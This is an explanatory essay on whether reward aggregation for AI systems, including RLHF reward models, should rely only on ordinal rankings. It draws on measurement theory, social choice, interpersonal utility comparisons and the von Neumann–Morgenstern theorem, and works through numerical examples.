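# Should reward aggregation for AI systems use only ordinal comparisons of value?

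## What would it mean to aggregate rewards by ordinal comparisons only?

Developers train many AI systems to increase a reward, a number that scores what the system did. A chess program's reward can come directly from the rules of the game. A chatbot has no such rules, so its reward usually has to represent what people think of its answers, and people disagree. Reward aggregation combines many sets of values into one number or one decision. These values may come from different people, different objectives (such as helpfulness and safety), rival moral theories, or the different prompts that one chatbot has to answer. Any of these can be called a *source*.

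A source can rank responses from best to worst, and it can also indicate how much better one response is than another. Aggregation is *ordinal-only* when the result depends only on the sources' rankings. Economists and philosophers were debating whether collective decisions should work this way long before language models existed, and their arguments now bear on how developers build rewards.

### Ordinal, cardinal and ratio scales

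The vocabulary comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. From 1932, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated whether anyone could measure a sensation such as loudness, but its members never agreed. Stevens (1946) argued in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* that their disagreement was about the meaning of the word "measurement". He proposed sorting scales by what one can do to the numbers without changing what they mean.

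On an *ordinal scale*, the numbers show only order. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals by hardness from 1 for the softest to 10 for the hardest. Squaring every number would preserve the ranking, as would any other increasing transformation, so the size of the gap between 3 and 4 has no meaning.

On a *cardinal scale*, which Stevens called an interval scale, differences are meaningful as well as order. Celsius, for example, converts to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32. A cardinal scale allows only conversions of this kind, which multiply by a positive number and add a constant. The rise from 10 to 30 degrees Celsius is twice the rise from 30 to 40, and the same is true in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 36 and 18 degrees. Ratios between the temperatures themselves are not preserved, since 60 and 30 degrees Celsius are 140 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit. The Stanford Encyclopedia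 of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* warns against thinking that an object at 60 degrees Celsius is twice as hot as one at 30, because zero on the Celsius scale does not mark an absence of temperature.

A *ratio scale* has a true zero, so only the unit is arbitrary. Length is measured on a ratio scale. A plank that is twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres, because converting inches to centimetres multiplies both lengths by 2.54.

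Stevens wrote that, strictly speaking, means should not be used with ordinal scales. Any increasing transformation of the scale keeps the same item at the median but can change which item is at the mean. He still tolerated averaging in practice, because psychologists routinely averaged ordinal scores and often learned something, and the size of the error depends on how unequal the scale's steps are. Survey ratings from 1 to 7 have the same problem, since the step from 5 to 6 may not equal the step from 6 to 7.

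### Three people and four responses

Suppose that a chatbot can give response A, B, C or D to some prompt, and that three people put a value on each.

| Response | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Sum | Sum with persons 1 and 2 multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 120 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 9 | 19 | 109 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 22 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

B has the higher sum, 19 to 12. Persons 1 and 2 each lose one point if the chatbot gives B rather than A, and person 3 gains nine. A wins a majority vote between the two, two to one.

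If we multiply the numbers of persons 1 and 2 by ten, everybody ranks the four responses exactly as before, but the sum now favours A, 120 to 109. A overtakes B once the factor exceeds 4.5, and we can't determine from the three rankings whether the right factor is one or ten. Moving a person's zero point doesn't affect the result. If we give person 3 an extra 100 points on every response in the original example, B still leads by seven. The sum therefore requires a common unit across people and meaningful differences within each person's values, neither of which the rankings provide.

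The main reason someone might want ordinal-only aggregation is that the scale of each person's rewards may be arbitrary. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) makes this argument for AI systems that serve people with different reward functions. A policy is the system's rule for acting, which gives each situation a probability distribution over actions. Doubling one person's rewards may change which policy maximises the sum of everyone's rewards, but it doesn't change which policy that person likes best. So an observer who infers rewards from how people act cannot tell the original rewards from the doubled ones. If no fact settles the unit, the policy that maximises the sum depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. A cruder worry is that people who choose their own numbers can gain influence by writing bigger ones.

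Suppose person 3's values in the same table were 0, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 instead of 0, 9, 2 and 1. Person 3 would still rank the options in the same order, with B first and A last, but would barely care which was chosen, and the sum would now favour A by 12 to 10.3. An ordinal-only rule must give the same answer in both cases. Anyone who thinks that B is right when person 3 cares a great deal and A is right when person 3 hardly cares must conclude that the rule gets one of the two cases wrong. Someone who denies that the strength of person 3's preferences can be compared with that of person 1's will not see this as a flaw.

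### Where training adds values together

People are the obvious sources, and usually many annotators label responses while the developer fits a single score to all the labels. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. When the conflicts are real, the fitted score is a collective decision, even if no one intended it to be. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly notes that pooled comparisons do not recover a neutral "human preference", and that the score partly reflects how the developer sampled the comparisons and chose the loss function.

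Aggregation also happens across objectives. A designer may score a system on several goals separately and then combine the scores into one with a scalarization function, in the simplest case a weighted sum. Something similar happens even with a single annotator. Lambert writes in *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of his textbook on learning from human feedback, that preference modelling at best compresses a reward with many dimensions into a single scalar.

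Aggregation over prompts gets less attention. A change that improves a model on one prompt can make it worse on another, and training settles such conflicts by maximising an average. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example with three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one of them, an improvement worth 100. Model B has slightly better style on the other two, worth 0.2 each. Counting only which model is better on each prompt favours B by two to one, although A's total advantage is 100 and B's is 0.4.

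Reinforcement learning in general also adds up rewards over a sequence of actions. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks the later rewards, so the total is proportional to the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)$, where $R(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 five steps away counts for about 5.9. That is more than a reward of 5 now, but we couldn't tell this from knowing only that 10 is better than 5. Sums over prompts and over time steps therefore need magnitudes even when only one person's values are involved.

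Much of the current debate concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which works in three stages. Annotators see a prompt $x$ with two responses, $y$ and $y'$, and pick the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, a learned function $r(x,y)$ that gives each response a number, to these choices. The usual link between choices and numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring $y$ to $y'$ is

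$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has an even chance of being chosen. With a reward gap of 1, the higher-reward response has about a 73 per cent chance, and with a gap of 3, about 95 per cent. The developer chooses the function $r$ that makes the recorded choices most likely. In the last stage, the developer trains the policy to maximize its average reward under $r$ across prompts, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but relies on the same Bradley–Terry assumption.

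Magnitudes matter in the last stage even for a single prompt. In the ideal result, according to Halpern and colleagues, each response gets a probability proportional to its starting probability times $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is its reward and a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. If person 1's values are the reward, A and B start out equally likely, and $\beta$ is 1, then values of 6 and 5 make A about 2.7 times as likely as B. Values of 60 and 50 make it about 22,000 times as likely, although the ranking is the same. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) notes, however, that at zero temperature any two reward functions that rank the responses to a prompt the same way produce the same behaviour on it. Zero temperature amounts to dropping the penalty, so the system always gives its top-scoring response.

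### Comparison data, rank-only rules and comparisons between sources

"Ordinal" can describe the data a developer collects, the rule that combines the sources, or a refusal to compare one source with another. An argument for one of these restrictions may not support the others.

Standard RLHF collects comparisons without recording how much better one response is than another. The Bradley–Terry model then infers magnitudes from how often one response beats another, though whether the resulting numbers are truly cardinal is a separate question. If annotators always picked the response they preferred, with no randomness, the data would contain only partial rankings, and so would anything a developer computed from them. Inferring magnitudes therefore requires an added assumption, such as that close calls produce divided answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists other assumptions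 built into the pipeline, including that each annotator has a preference to report and that aggregation recovers a true signal when annotators disagree. Whitfill and Slocum object to collecting only comparisons and want annotators to state magnitudes directly. They treat the preferences as those of a single source, the model's developer, so their argument doesn't require comparing magnitudes between people.

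A developer can also know the magnitudes and choose not to use them. Alamdari and colleagues start with a complete reward function for each person, work out how each person would rank the possible policies, and apply voting rules to those rankings. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) states the general condition for such a rule, which it credits to the economist Kenneth Arrow: the collective ranking must not change when any increasing transformation is applied to each person's utilities, even if the transformation differs from person to person. The policies being ranked involve chance, however, and a ranking of gambles carries more information than a ranking of sure outcomes.

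Refusing to compare values between sources is a weaker requirement than using only ranks. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026), a game theory paper, formalizes it by requiring that the collective ranking stay the same when each player's payoffs are separately rescaled and shifted. Differences within one player's payoffs can still be compared with each other, but not with differences in another player's payoffs. The Nash product, which multiplies the players' gains over a baseline, meets this requirement. In the three-person example, with each person's worst response as the baseline, B scores 5 × 5 × 9 = 225 and A scores 6 × 6 × 0 = 0. Multiplying the values of persons 1 and 2 by ten multiplies every product by a hundred, so the order cannot change.

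Yet the Nash product does not rely only on ordinal comparisons. Suppose response X gives two people gains of 4 and 1, while response Y gives them 2 and 3. The products are 4 and 6, so Y wins. If the first person's gain from X rises to 10, both people still rank the responses the same way, but X now wins by 10 to 6.

The difference between these two demands affects how far the case for rank-based rules extends. Alamdari and colleagues object that a sum of rewards can change when one person's unit changes. That is a good reason to want a rule unaffected by such changes, but the Nash product meets that requirement, and so does a sum in which each person's values are first rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They list methods based on Nash welfare among those that fail their test, which is correct for products of raw values, because adding a constant to one person's values can change how the options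 rank. Using gains over a baseline that moves with each person's scale removes this problem. Discarding the magnitudes within each person's values as well requires a further argument.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* quotes Arrow's reason for using only rankings, which was that comparing utilities between people has no meaning, and that measuring one person's utility has no meaning relevant to welfare comparisons. It also reports the economist Amartya Sen's reply that a planner who has to judge which outcomes are socially better may need more than rankings, even if a voting method does not. RLHF doesn't fit neatly as either a voting method or a planner's judgment. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, observe that voters in the textbook setting rank a fixed list of candidates to choose a winner, whereas RLHF annotators each see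 a few pairs from an unlimited space of texts, producing a real-valued score for responses that nobody has compared.

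## Which comparisons of value are legitimate?

Arrow uses only rankings because he rejects both comparing utilities between people and measuring a single person's utility. To argue that only ordinal aggregation makes sense, one must reject both, since someone who rejects only the comparisons can still use the Nash product. Most of the sceptical arguments are only against comparing utilities between people.

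### Robbins on the satisfactions of rich and poor

The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons saw no way to compare the amount of feeling in one mind with that in another (quoted in Narens and Luce 1983). Lionel Robbins (1932) gave the classic statement of this view in his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, where he attacked a popular argument for redistribution. According to that argument, people value an extra pound less the more income they have, so a rich person must value the last pound less than a poor person does. Moving that pound from rich to poor would then raise total satisfaction, as long as the transfer didn't reduce production.

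Robbins objected to moving from comparisons of what money is worth to one person to comparisons of what it is worth to two different people. If two economists disagree about whether A prefers *n* to *m* at certain prices, they can ask A, or offer A the choice and watch. But suppose they disagree about how A's satisfaction from £1,000 a year compares with B's from £2,000. Asking won't help if A and B each claim to get more. A blood test wouldn't measure satisfaction, and neither person can find out by introspection what is going on in the other's mind.

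Robbins conceded that people compare each other's satisfaction all the time, but thought they relied on conventions. Western democracies assume for tax purposes that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes. If a visitor from another civilisation insisted that his own caste got ten times as much, we could laugh at him or get angry, but we couldn't prove him wrong. Robbins concluded that these comparisons are "essentially normative" and don't belong in pure science.

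Robbins's conclusion is weaker than people often suggest. He allowed that we can justify the assumption of equal satisfaction by its convenience or by our ultimate moral standards. In a 1938 comment, reprinted as Robbins (1997), *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he called the practical implications of his disagreement with another economist "very slender". On his view, a developer who gives every annotator's label equal weight adopts a convention, much as a tax authority does, and has to defend it on ethical or practical grounds because no measurement can establish it.

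It is harder to tell whether Robbins also doubted magnitudes within one person, because he changed the key sentence. In the first edition, he wrote that economics need not assume magnitudes that can be compared "as between individual scales". He dropped those four words from the second edition of 1935, so the sentence can now be read as a doubt about any magnitudes behind a ranking. But he still compares two people in his examples, and he says only that economics can do without the assumption, not that it is false.

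### The ordinalist argument

The case against using magnitudes of utility, even within one person, came from the theory of demand. Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value*, credited it to the economist Vilfredo Pareto. If we know how much utility someone gets from every bundle of goods, we can work out how they rank the bundles, but we can't work out the utilities from the ranking. Five bundles ranked from worst to best could have utilities of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, or of 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, and the person's behaviour would fit both equally well.

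Hicks and Allen then rebuilt demand theory without amounts of utility. Their main tool was the marginal rate of substitution, which is how much of one good would just compensate someone for losing a small unit of another. Suppose a person has two apples and three pears, and their utility from $x$ apples and $y$ pears is $xy$. Their marginal utility is 3 per apple and 2 per pear, so at the margin it takes 1.5 pears to make up for each apple lost. If we use $(xy)^2$ instead, the marginal utilities become 36 and 24, but their ratio is still 1.5.

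Whether marginal utility diminishes, however, depends on which formula represents the ranking. With the number of pears fixed, each extra apple adds the same amount to $xy$, a growing amount to $(xy)^2$ and a shrinking amount to $\sqrt{xy}$, yet all three rank every bundle identically. This is a problem for the argument for redistribution even before anyone compares a rich person with a poor one, because a ranking of bundles can't establish that even one person's marginal utility falls.

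This argument excludes magnitudes within a single source, but only if choices among sure bundles are all the evidence we have. Choices among gambles may provide more. The argument also depends on the task. Someone can explain the price of apples without knowing how much anybody enjoys them, but may need to know this to decide whose interests should prevail. Hicks himself thought that the older theories of public finance could return as a special case of a wider theory if an ethical postulate were added. Ng (1997) calls the shift from subjective concepts to preference and choice an important advance in method, but thinks that economists took it too far and left themselves unable to tackle many important problems.

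There are also positions between a bare ranking and full cardinal values. A person may be able to say that going from C to B is a bigger improvement than going from B to A without being able to put a number on either. *Ordinal Intensity-Efficient Allocations* (2020) uses such intensities of preference, without cardinal utility, to choose among Pareto-efficient allocations, where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Even this modest use of intensity requires some comparison between people.

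### Hausman on preference satisfaction

*Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* distinguishes comparisons of levels (is Ira better off with *x* than Jill is with *y*?) from comparisons of differences (does Ira gain more from one change than Jill gains from another?), and adds that choice behaviour alone can't establish whether the strengths of different people's preferences are comparable. The philosopher Daniel Hausman went further in 1995. He argued that if well-being consists of satisfied preferences, the trouble lies in what we are trying to compare, and better evidence wouldn't help. Grilo (2026), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, posted a summary of his article that a language model wrote and that Hausman called accurate. The argument runs as follows:

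1. If a person's welfare is the satisfaction of their preferences, nobody can compare different people's welfare in a morally acceptable way.
2. If nobody can do that, then utilitarianism and virtually every other moral view is untenable, because benevolence and justice require us to compare how well off people are.
3. So either those moral views are untenable, or welfare is not the satisfaction of preferences.

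Hausman rejects the preference theory of welfare and keeps comparisons between people. Most of his article defends the first premise by taking literally the slogan that utility represents preference. On this reading, a utility number indicates only where an outcome stands in someone's ranking. It doesn't measure a feeling or any other good that people have more or less of.

If the numbers are ordinal, we can't compare differences in value between people, because such differences have no meaning even within one person's ranking. Hausman concludes that the top, the bottom and everywhere in between are the only positions in ordinal rankings that we can compare across people. To say that Jill is better off than Ira because she is higher in her ranking than he is in his, we would need to measure how high each of them is. We could count the alternatives above and below them, but the count depends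 on how we divide up the alternatives. In the chatbot example, person 1 ranks B second out of four responses. If we add ten trivial variations on A, B drops to twelfth out of fourteen, although person 1 thinks no worse of it. Hausman also argues that the count would be morally irrelevant, because it depends on accidents such as which alternatives a person can imagine.

Next, he grants that people's preferences have magnitudes. If the scale has no upper or lower limit, magnitudes still don't let us compare people, because everybody is infinitely far from both ends. If the scale does have limits, he thinks exactly one method of comparison is correct, which sets the best alternative each person has conceived of at 1 and the worst at 0. When Ira and Jill are both at 0, neither has any preference satisfied, so anyone who insists that Jill is lower must be comparing something other than preference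 satisfaction.

This zero-one rule gives strange results. Suppose someone's life is worth 60 to them on a scale where the worst thing they can imagine is 0 and the best is 100. The rule puts them at 0.6. If they then learn to imagine a bliss worth 200, they fall to 0.3, although nothing in their life has got worse. Hausman accepts that this is implausible and blames the preference theory of welfare. He gives much the same answer to earlier objections to the rule from the philosopher John Rawls and the economists Amartya Sen and Peter Hammond. Grilo dislikes the rule because it seems to make a bacterium's move from its worst state to its best as good as a human's. A commenter replied that this follows only if bacteria have preferences that matter morally.

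In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, a 1996 critical note with the same title as Hausman's paper, Ruth Weintraub rejects his arguments that the zero-one rule is the only way to compare preferences. She also thinks his standard is too demanding, because other plausible theories of well-being would fail too if every theory had to permit ethically acceptable comparisons.

Even if Hausman is right, his argument gives little support for using only rankings. He considers what would follow if magnitudes within one person were meaningless and what would follow if they weren't, but he doesn't show that they are meaningless. Where people have bounded magnitudes, his argument supports a particular common scale, which a developer could use to add values up. The argument does create a problem for developers who treat a reward fitted to preferences as a measure of welfare, because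 they need some reason to think that equal rewards for two people mean equal welfare.

### Imagining ourselves in another person's place

The economist John Harsanyi thought that we compare people's well-being by imagining ourselves in their place, with their tastes and upbringing as well as their circumstances. Ordinary moral life depends on our being able to do this. Anyone who has one painkiller and two injured friends has to judge who is in more pain, and it would be odd to refuse on the grounds that the question has no meaning. (Harsanyi also derived a sum of utilities from the way people rank gambles, but that is a separate argument.)

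Harsanyi's answer to scepticism like Robbins's was that if two people are alike in every respect we can observe, we have no reason to suppose a hidden difference in how much they feel. The visitor who claims ten times the satisfaction for his caste would then have to point to some observable difference. That demand seems fair when people are very similar, but most disagreements over whose interests matter more involve people who are not. For those cases, he relied on general psychological laws about how a person's biology and background shape their reactions.

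Hausman doubts that such laws could let us compare how well different people's preferences are satisfied. We may know roughly how upbringing causes people to have certain preferences, but we would need laws that connect those preferences, and the state of the world, to an impersonal measure of how well the preferences are satisfied, and he sees no possible evidence for them. Nor would it help to ask people whether they would rather be Ira with *x* or Jill with *y*. Someone might choose to be Jill because she is noble, while thinking that Ira is better off. And if they choose to be Ira because he is better off, they must already have made the comparison that their preference was supposed to explain.

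These objections are persuasive if imagination has to measure preference satisfaction, but they are much weaker if well-being includes pain, health or friendship, since people imagining themselves in someone else's place may be thinking about these things. Like Harsanyi, Hausman accepts that everyday comparisons work by empathy, but he takes this as further evidence that people don't really believe the preference theory.

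A richer theory of well-being still leaves a measurement problem. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) think it is solvable in principle, and that more information is available than the classroom model of choice assumes, enough to compare differences in utility between people scientifically. Other theories compare people's resources, opportunities or years of healthy life instead of their satisfaction. But Marcus Pivato (2010) points out in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that someone then has to combine health, wealth, freedom and so on into one index, and explain why the same index suits two people with very different goals.

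### Approximate comparisons

We can compare some people's well-being even when we can't compare everyone's precisely, though much of the dispute assumes that we must be able to do both or neither. In Pivato's example, Zara is safe and healthy, and so is everyone close to her. Juan and the people close to him are either prisoners in a concentration camp or dying of haemorrhagic fever. Zara is better off than Juan on any sensible account of well-being. If both lived in similar comfort, we might have no idea which was better off. Sen made a similar point by asking whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome outweighed the losses of all the other Romans.

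Pivato represents this with an incomplete order, in which some pairs of lives are comparable and others aren't. He argues that people already make such comparisons across their own lives. Someone who says they enjoy the piano more now than they did as a teenager is comparing two minds, and so is someone deciding whether to have therapy that will change what they want. He also assumes that each of us can accurately judge only people who are psychologically similar to us, and shows how to build a general system of comparisons from these local judgments if they are consistent with one another.

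Sen's own version used weights, and it can be tried on the chatbot example. Replacing A with B costs persons 1 and 2 one point each and gives person 3 nine points. If one of person 3's points counts as 1, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights on the other two people's points, B is better whenever

$$w_1 + w_2 < 9.$$

Suppose we assume only that nobody's points count for more than three times as much as anybody else's. The two weights then add up to at most 6, so B is better on every weighting we allow, though A still wins a majority vote. If we allow ratios of up to ten, A is better on some weightings and B on others, so the method doesn't rank them. C is better than D on any positive weights, because all three people prefer it.

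So a developer can reject some results of ordinal-only rules without knowing an exact exchange rate between people. A rough limit on that rate may be enough. Using weights this way does assume that differences in each person's points are meaningful, whereas Pivato's own model starts from an order and needs no such numbers. In an earlier paper, *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Pivato (2009) noted that if we allow no comparisons between people, every Pareto-efficient outcome counts as equally desirable. In the chatbot example, A and B would then rank equally, however much was at stake for person 3.

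### What do the numbers represent?

Multiplying the values of persons 1 and 2 by ten changed the option with the higher sum from B to A. Jacob Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, gives a reason to be careful about concluding from this that the sum depends on something arbitrary.

Theorists usually give each person a function that assigns numbers to the alternatives. They then require the collective ranking to stay the same whenever we replace those numbers with others that represent the same facts. But as Sen had noticed, we can't tell from the numbers alone whether the facts have changed. Doubling everyone's numbers could mean that everyone is twice as well off, or only that we have halved the unit.

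Nebel therefore removes the numbers and works with what they were supposed to represent. Each person $i$ has a set $\mathbb{V}_i$ of values, meaning degrees to which something can be good for that person. Like heights, these values are not themselves numbers. Two people whose values are comparable share one set, so Nebel can state directly within the framework whether interpersonal comparisons exist.

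In the chatbot example, multiplying by ten could mean that persons 1 and 2 care ten times as much as we thought. The sum should then change, because the facts have changed. Or it could mean that we are now writing their values in tenths of a point. Adding their numbers to person 3's would then be like adding grams to kilograms, and we would need to convert the units first. The example doesn't show, on either reading, that there is no common unit.

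Nebel's framework neither assumes nor shows that values have a quantitative structure or are comparable between people, and he grants that a theory which passes the usual rescaling tests is preferable, other things being equal. But the framework does prevent us from inferring facts about value from the choice of an aggregation rule. Somebody can believe that well-being has comparable magnitudes and still choose a rule that ignores them, for instance because they think the magnitudes are morally irrelevant. Alamdari and colleagues' worry remains a serious practical problem about evidence, because developers who learn only from behaviour can't tell which reading is true.

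### Incommensurable values within one person

All of this assumes that each person can at least rank the options. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, question that too. Their example is a person choosing between staying in a democracy, where they are at severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may neither prefer one option nor find the two equally good. They call this a preferential gap.

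A gap is different from a tie. If someone valued the two countries exactly equally, a slightly higher salary in one should decide the choice. With a gap, the person may still be unable to decide after the pay rise. Giving each option a single number can't represent a gap, because any two numbers are either equal or unequal. An annotator who has to pick a response anyway may choose differently on different days, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to those divided answers would give the two responses nearly equal rewards.

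Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest several alternatives. A reward could be a vector with one entry for each kind of value, or an interval instead of a point. Under a simple interval scheme, an option worth 3 to 7 could not be ranked against one worth 4 to 6, but an option worth 8 to 9 would rank above both. They also propose modelling human decisions in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by separate standards, then combines these evaluations where possible, and finally acts on a ranking that may be incomplete.

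Their criticism of the single scalar that reward models produce applies equally to rank-based rules that require every person to rank every pair of options, so it doesn't favor those rules over scalar rewards. Arrow's framework requires such complete rankings, though it allows ties. Incommensurability doesn't rule out magnitudes either. The would-be emigrant may know that one country is much freer than another and only slightly richer, and still not know how to trade freedom against wealth. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow norms, suited to each system's role, that the people affected have agreed on, rather than have developers rely on better rankings.

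### Who defends the full restriction?

Some economists have denied both that utility has magnitudes within a person and that it can be compared between people. An article on Mises Wire, an Austrian economics website, attributes this view to Ludwig von Mises and Murray Rothbard. On this view, a person may rank their tenth dollar above their ten-millionth, but the ranking doesn't reflect units of utility, and if we can't measure one person's utility, it makes no sense to measure it against another's. The article adds that Robbins didn't hold this view. He was willing to assume, on ethical grounds, that people have an "equal capacity for satisfaction". Rothbard criticised him for this in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, objecting that it is hard even to make sense of such a capacity.

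The inference from one person to two is sound if "measure" means assigning a cardinal number, but it doesn't rule out every comparison. Someone could deny that Zara's well-being has a magnitude and still think she is better off than Juan. Rothbard's position therefore needs a separate argument against comparing levels, such as Hausman's, which works only for people who think well-being is the satisfaction of preferences.

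Among proposals for AI, the voting rules of Alamdari and colleagues come close in practice to the full restriction to ordinal comparisons. But their objection to an arbitrary unit doesn't apply to the magnitudes within each person's rewards, and their method depends on those magnitudes. Policies have uncertain outcomes, so working out which of two policies a person would prefer requires knowing how much that person values each outcome.

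## Does ranking risky options already yield cardinal values?

Alamdari and colleagues start with magnitudes and work out how each person would rank the policies. In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that the inference also works in reverse. If we know how someone ranks enough risky options, we can work out how large the gaps between the sure outcomes are for that person. Hicks and Allen considered only sure bundles, but people and AI systems also choose among gambles.

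### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

A lottery assigns probabilities to outcomes. A chatbot that gives response A with probability 5/6 and response D otherwise is offering its user a lottery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four axioms for how a person ranks lotteries $L$, $M$ and $N$:

1. Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person finds at least one to be at least as good as the other.
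2. Transitivity: if $L$ is at least as good as $M$, and $M$ is at least as good as $N$, then $L$ is at least as good as $N$.
3. Continuity: if the person ranks them in that order, some mixture of $L$ and $N$ is exactly as good as $M$.
4. Independence: $L$ is at least as good as $M$ exactly when a mixture of $L$ and $N$ is at least as good as a mixture of $M$ and $N$ in the same proportions.

If a person's ranking satisfies all four, there is a utility function $u$ such that the person ranks lotteries by their expected utility, $\sum_x p(x)\,u(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability of outcome $x$. Only the zero and the unit of $u$ are arbitrary, so $u$ is a cardinal scale.

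In the chatbot example, person 1 ranks A first, then B, C and D. We can choose the zero and the unit, so let D be worth 0 and A be worth 6. We then ask person 1 to choose between B for certain and a gamble that gives A or D, and we vary the chance of A. If person 1 is indifferent when that chance is 5/6, B must be worth

$$\tfrac{5}{6}\times 6+\tfrac{1}{6}\times 0=5.$$

If person 1 is indifferent between C and a 1/6 chance of A, C is worth 1. These are the values in the original table, and person 1 never had to say how much better one response was than another. Squaring the values, to 36, 25, 1 and 0, would keep the four responses in the same order, but the first gamble would then be worth 30 and B 25, so person 1 would no longer be indifferent between the two.

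Since B is as good as a 5/6 chance of A, independence lets us replace B with that gamble wherever it appears as a prize, and we can do the same with C. A coin toss between B and C then becomes an even chance of A or D, because half of 5/6 plus half of 1/6 is 1/2, so person 1 must be indifferent between the two. This can only be true if going from B to A is worth exactly as much to person 1 as going from D to C, so a ranking of gambles contains comparisons of differences in value.

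Preferences over gambles can also distinguish cases that a ranking of the four responses can't. Person 3's ranking was the same with values of 0, 9, 2 and 1 as with values of 0, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. But in the first case person 3 would rather toss a coin for A or B than have C for certain, since the toss is worth 4.5 and C is worth 2. In the second case person 3 would rather have C, since it is worth 0.2 and the toss is worth 0.15.

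### Policies and language models

A policy is a lottery too, since the system may choose its actions at random and the world may respond unpredictably. Alamdari and colleagues describe a policy $\pi$ by its state-action frequencies $d_\pi(s,a)$, which measure how much of its time the system can expect to spend taking action $a$ in state $s$. The policy's expected return is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

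If a delivery robot spends 70 per cent of its steps driving, worth 10 each, and 30 per cent waiting, worth 4 each, its average return is 8.2. This average is linear in the frequencies, so a policy whose frequencies lie halfway between those of two others has a return halfway between theirs. Policies therefore mix as lotteries do, and a full ranking of them by expected return determines their returns up to the choice of zero and unit.

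This also fixes the rewards when there is only one step, but with several steps, the same returns can come from rewards spread differently over time. Suppose the robot must leave a corridor on the step after it enters. We could give it 2 extra points for entering and take away 2 points for leaving (or $2/\gamma$, if we discount later rewards by $\gamma$), and every policy would have the same return as before.

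The theorem also doesn't guarantee that per-step rewards can represent someone's preferences. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) applies it to lotteries over trajectories, which are complete histories of states and actions. If the preferences satisfy the theorem's axioms, each trajectory gets a value, but splitting that value into per-step rewards requires further axioms. Three groups of researchers have proposed such axioms, and in each case the resulting discount factor can vary from step to step.

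Whitfill and Slocum prove a version of the theorem for language models. They consider a developer who ranks whole models, where a model gives each prompt $x$ a probability distribution $\pi(y|x)$ over responses $y$. The developer's ranking satisfies the four axioms if and only if some function $r$ exists such that the developer ranks models by

$$\sum_x\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,r(x,y).$$

Their proof treats prompts like the possible states of the world in a theory of choice under uncertainty. Such theories usually assume that an outcome has the same value in every state. Whitfill and Slocum drop this assumption because a good answer to one prompt may be useless for another.

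They also show how much freedom is left in $r$. Another function $r'$ represents the same ranking of models exactly when

$$r'(x,y)=a\,r(x,y)+b(x),\qquad a>0.$$

The shift $b(x)$ can differ from prompt to prompt because a model doesn't choose its prompts. If we add 50 to the reward for every response to a medical prompt, every model's total rises by 50. The factor $a$ has to be the same for every prompt. In the example of a medical error worth 100 and two style improvements worth 0.2 each, dividing only the medical rewards by a thousand would reduce model A's medical advantage to 0.1. Model B would then win because its style advantage totals 0.4.

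A ranking of models can rule that change out. Suppose the developer is indifferent between one of the style improvements and a 0.2 percentage point cut in the chance of the medical error. Avoiding the error must then matter 500 times as much as the style improvement. A developer who only compares responses to the same prompt never makes this trade-off, which is why Whitfill and Slocum can prove an impossibility result for such data.

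So the theorem gives developers a reason to believe that values have magnitudes, but it requires rankings of lotteries or whole models, and in standard RLHF annotators compare two specific texts. Whitfill and Slocum say it might take an annotator weeks to decide which of two well-known chatbots they prefer. They suggest inferring magnitudes from choices between lotteries as future work.

### Preferences that violate the axioms

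The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known challenge to independence in 1953. It consists of two choices. The first is between a 10 per cent chance of \$5 million and an 11 per cent chance of \$1 million. The second is between \$1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of \$1 million, a 10 per cent chance of \$5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most people take the chance of \$5 million in the first choice and the certain \$1 million in the second. No utility function can represent both choices. Let $u_1$ and $u_5$ be the utilities of \$1 million and \$5 million, and let the utility of getting nothing be 0. The first choice implies that $0.1u_5>0.11u_1$. The second implies that $u_1>0.89u_1+0.1u_5$, which simplifies to $0.11u_1>0.1u_5$.

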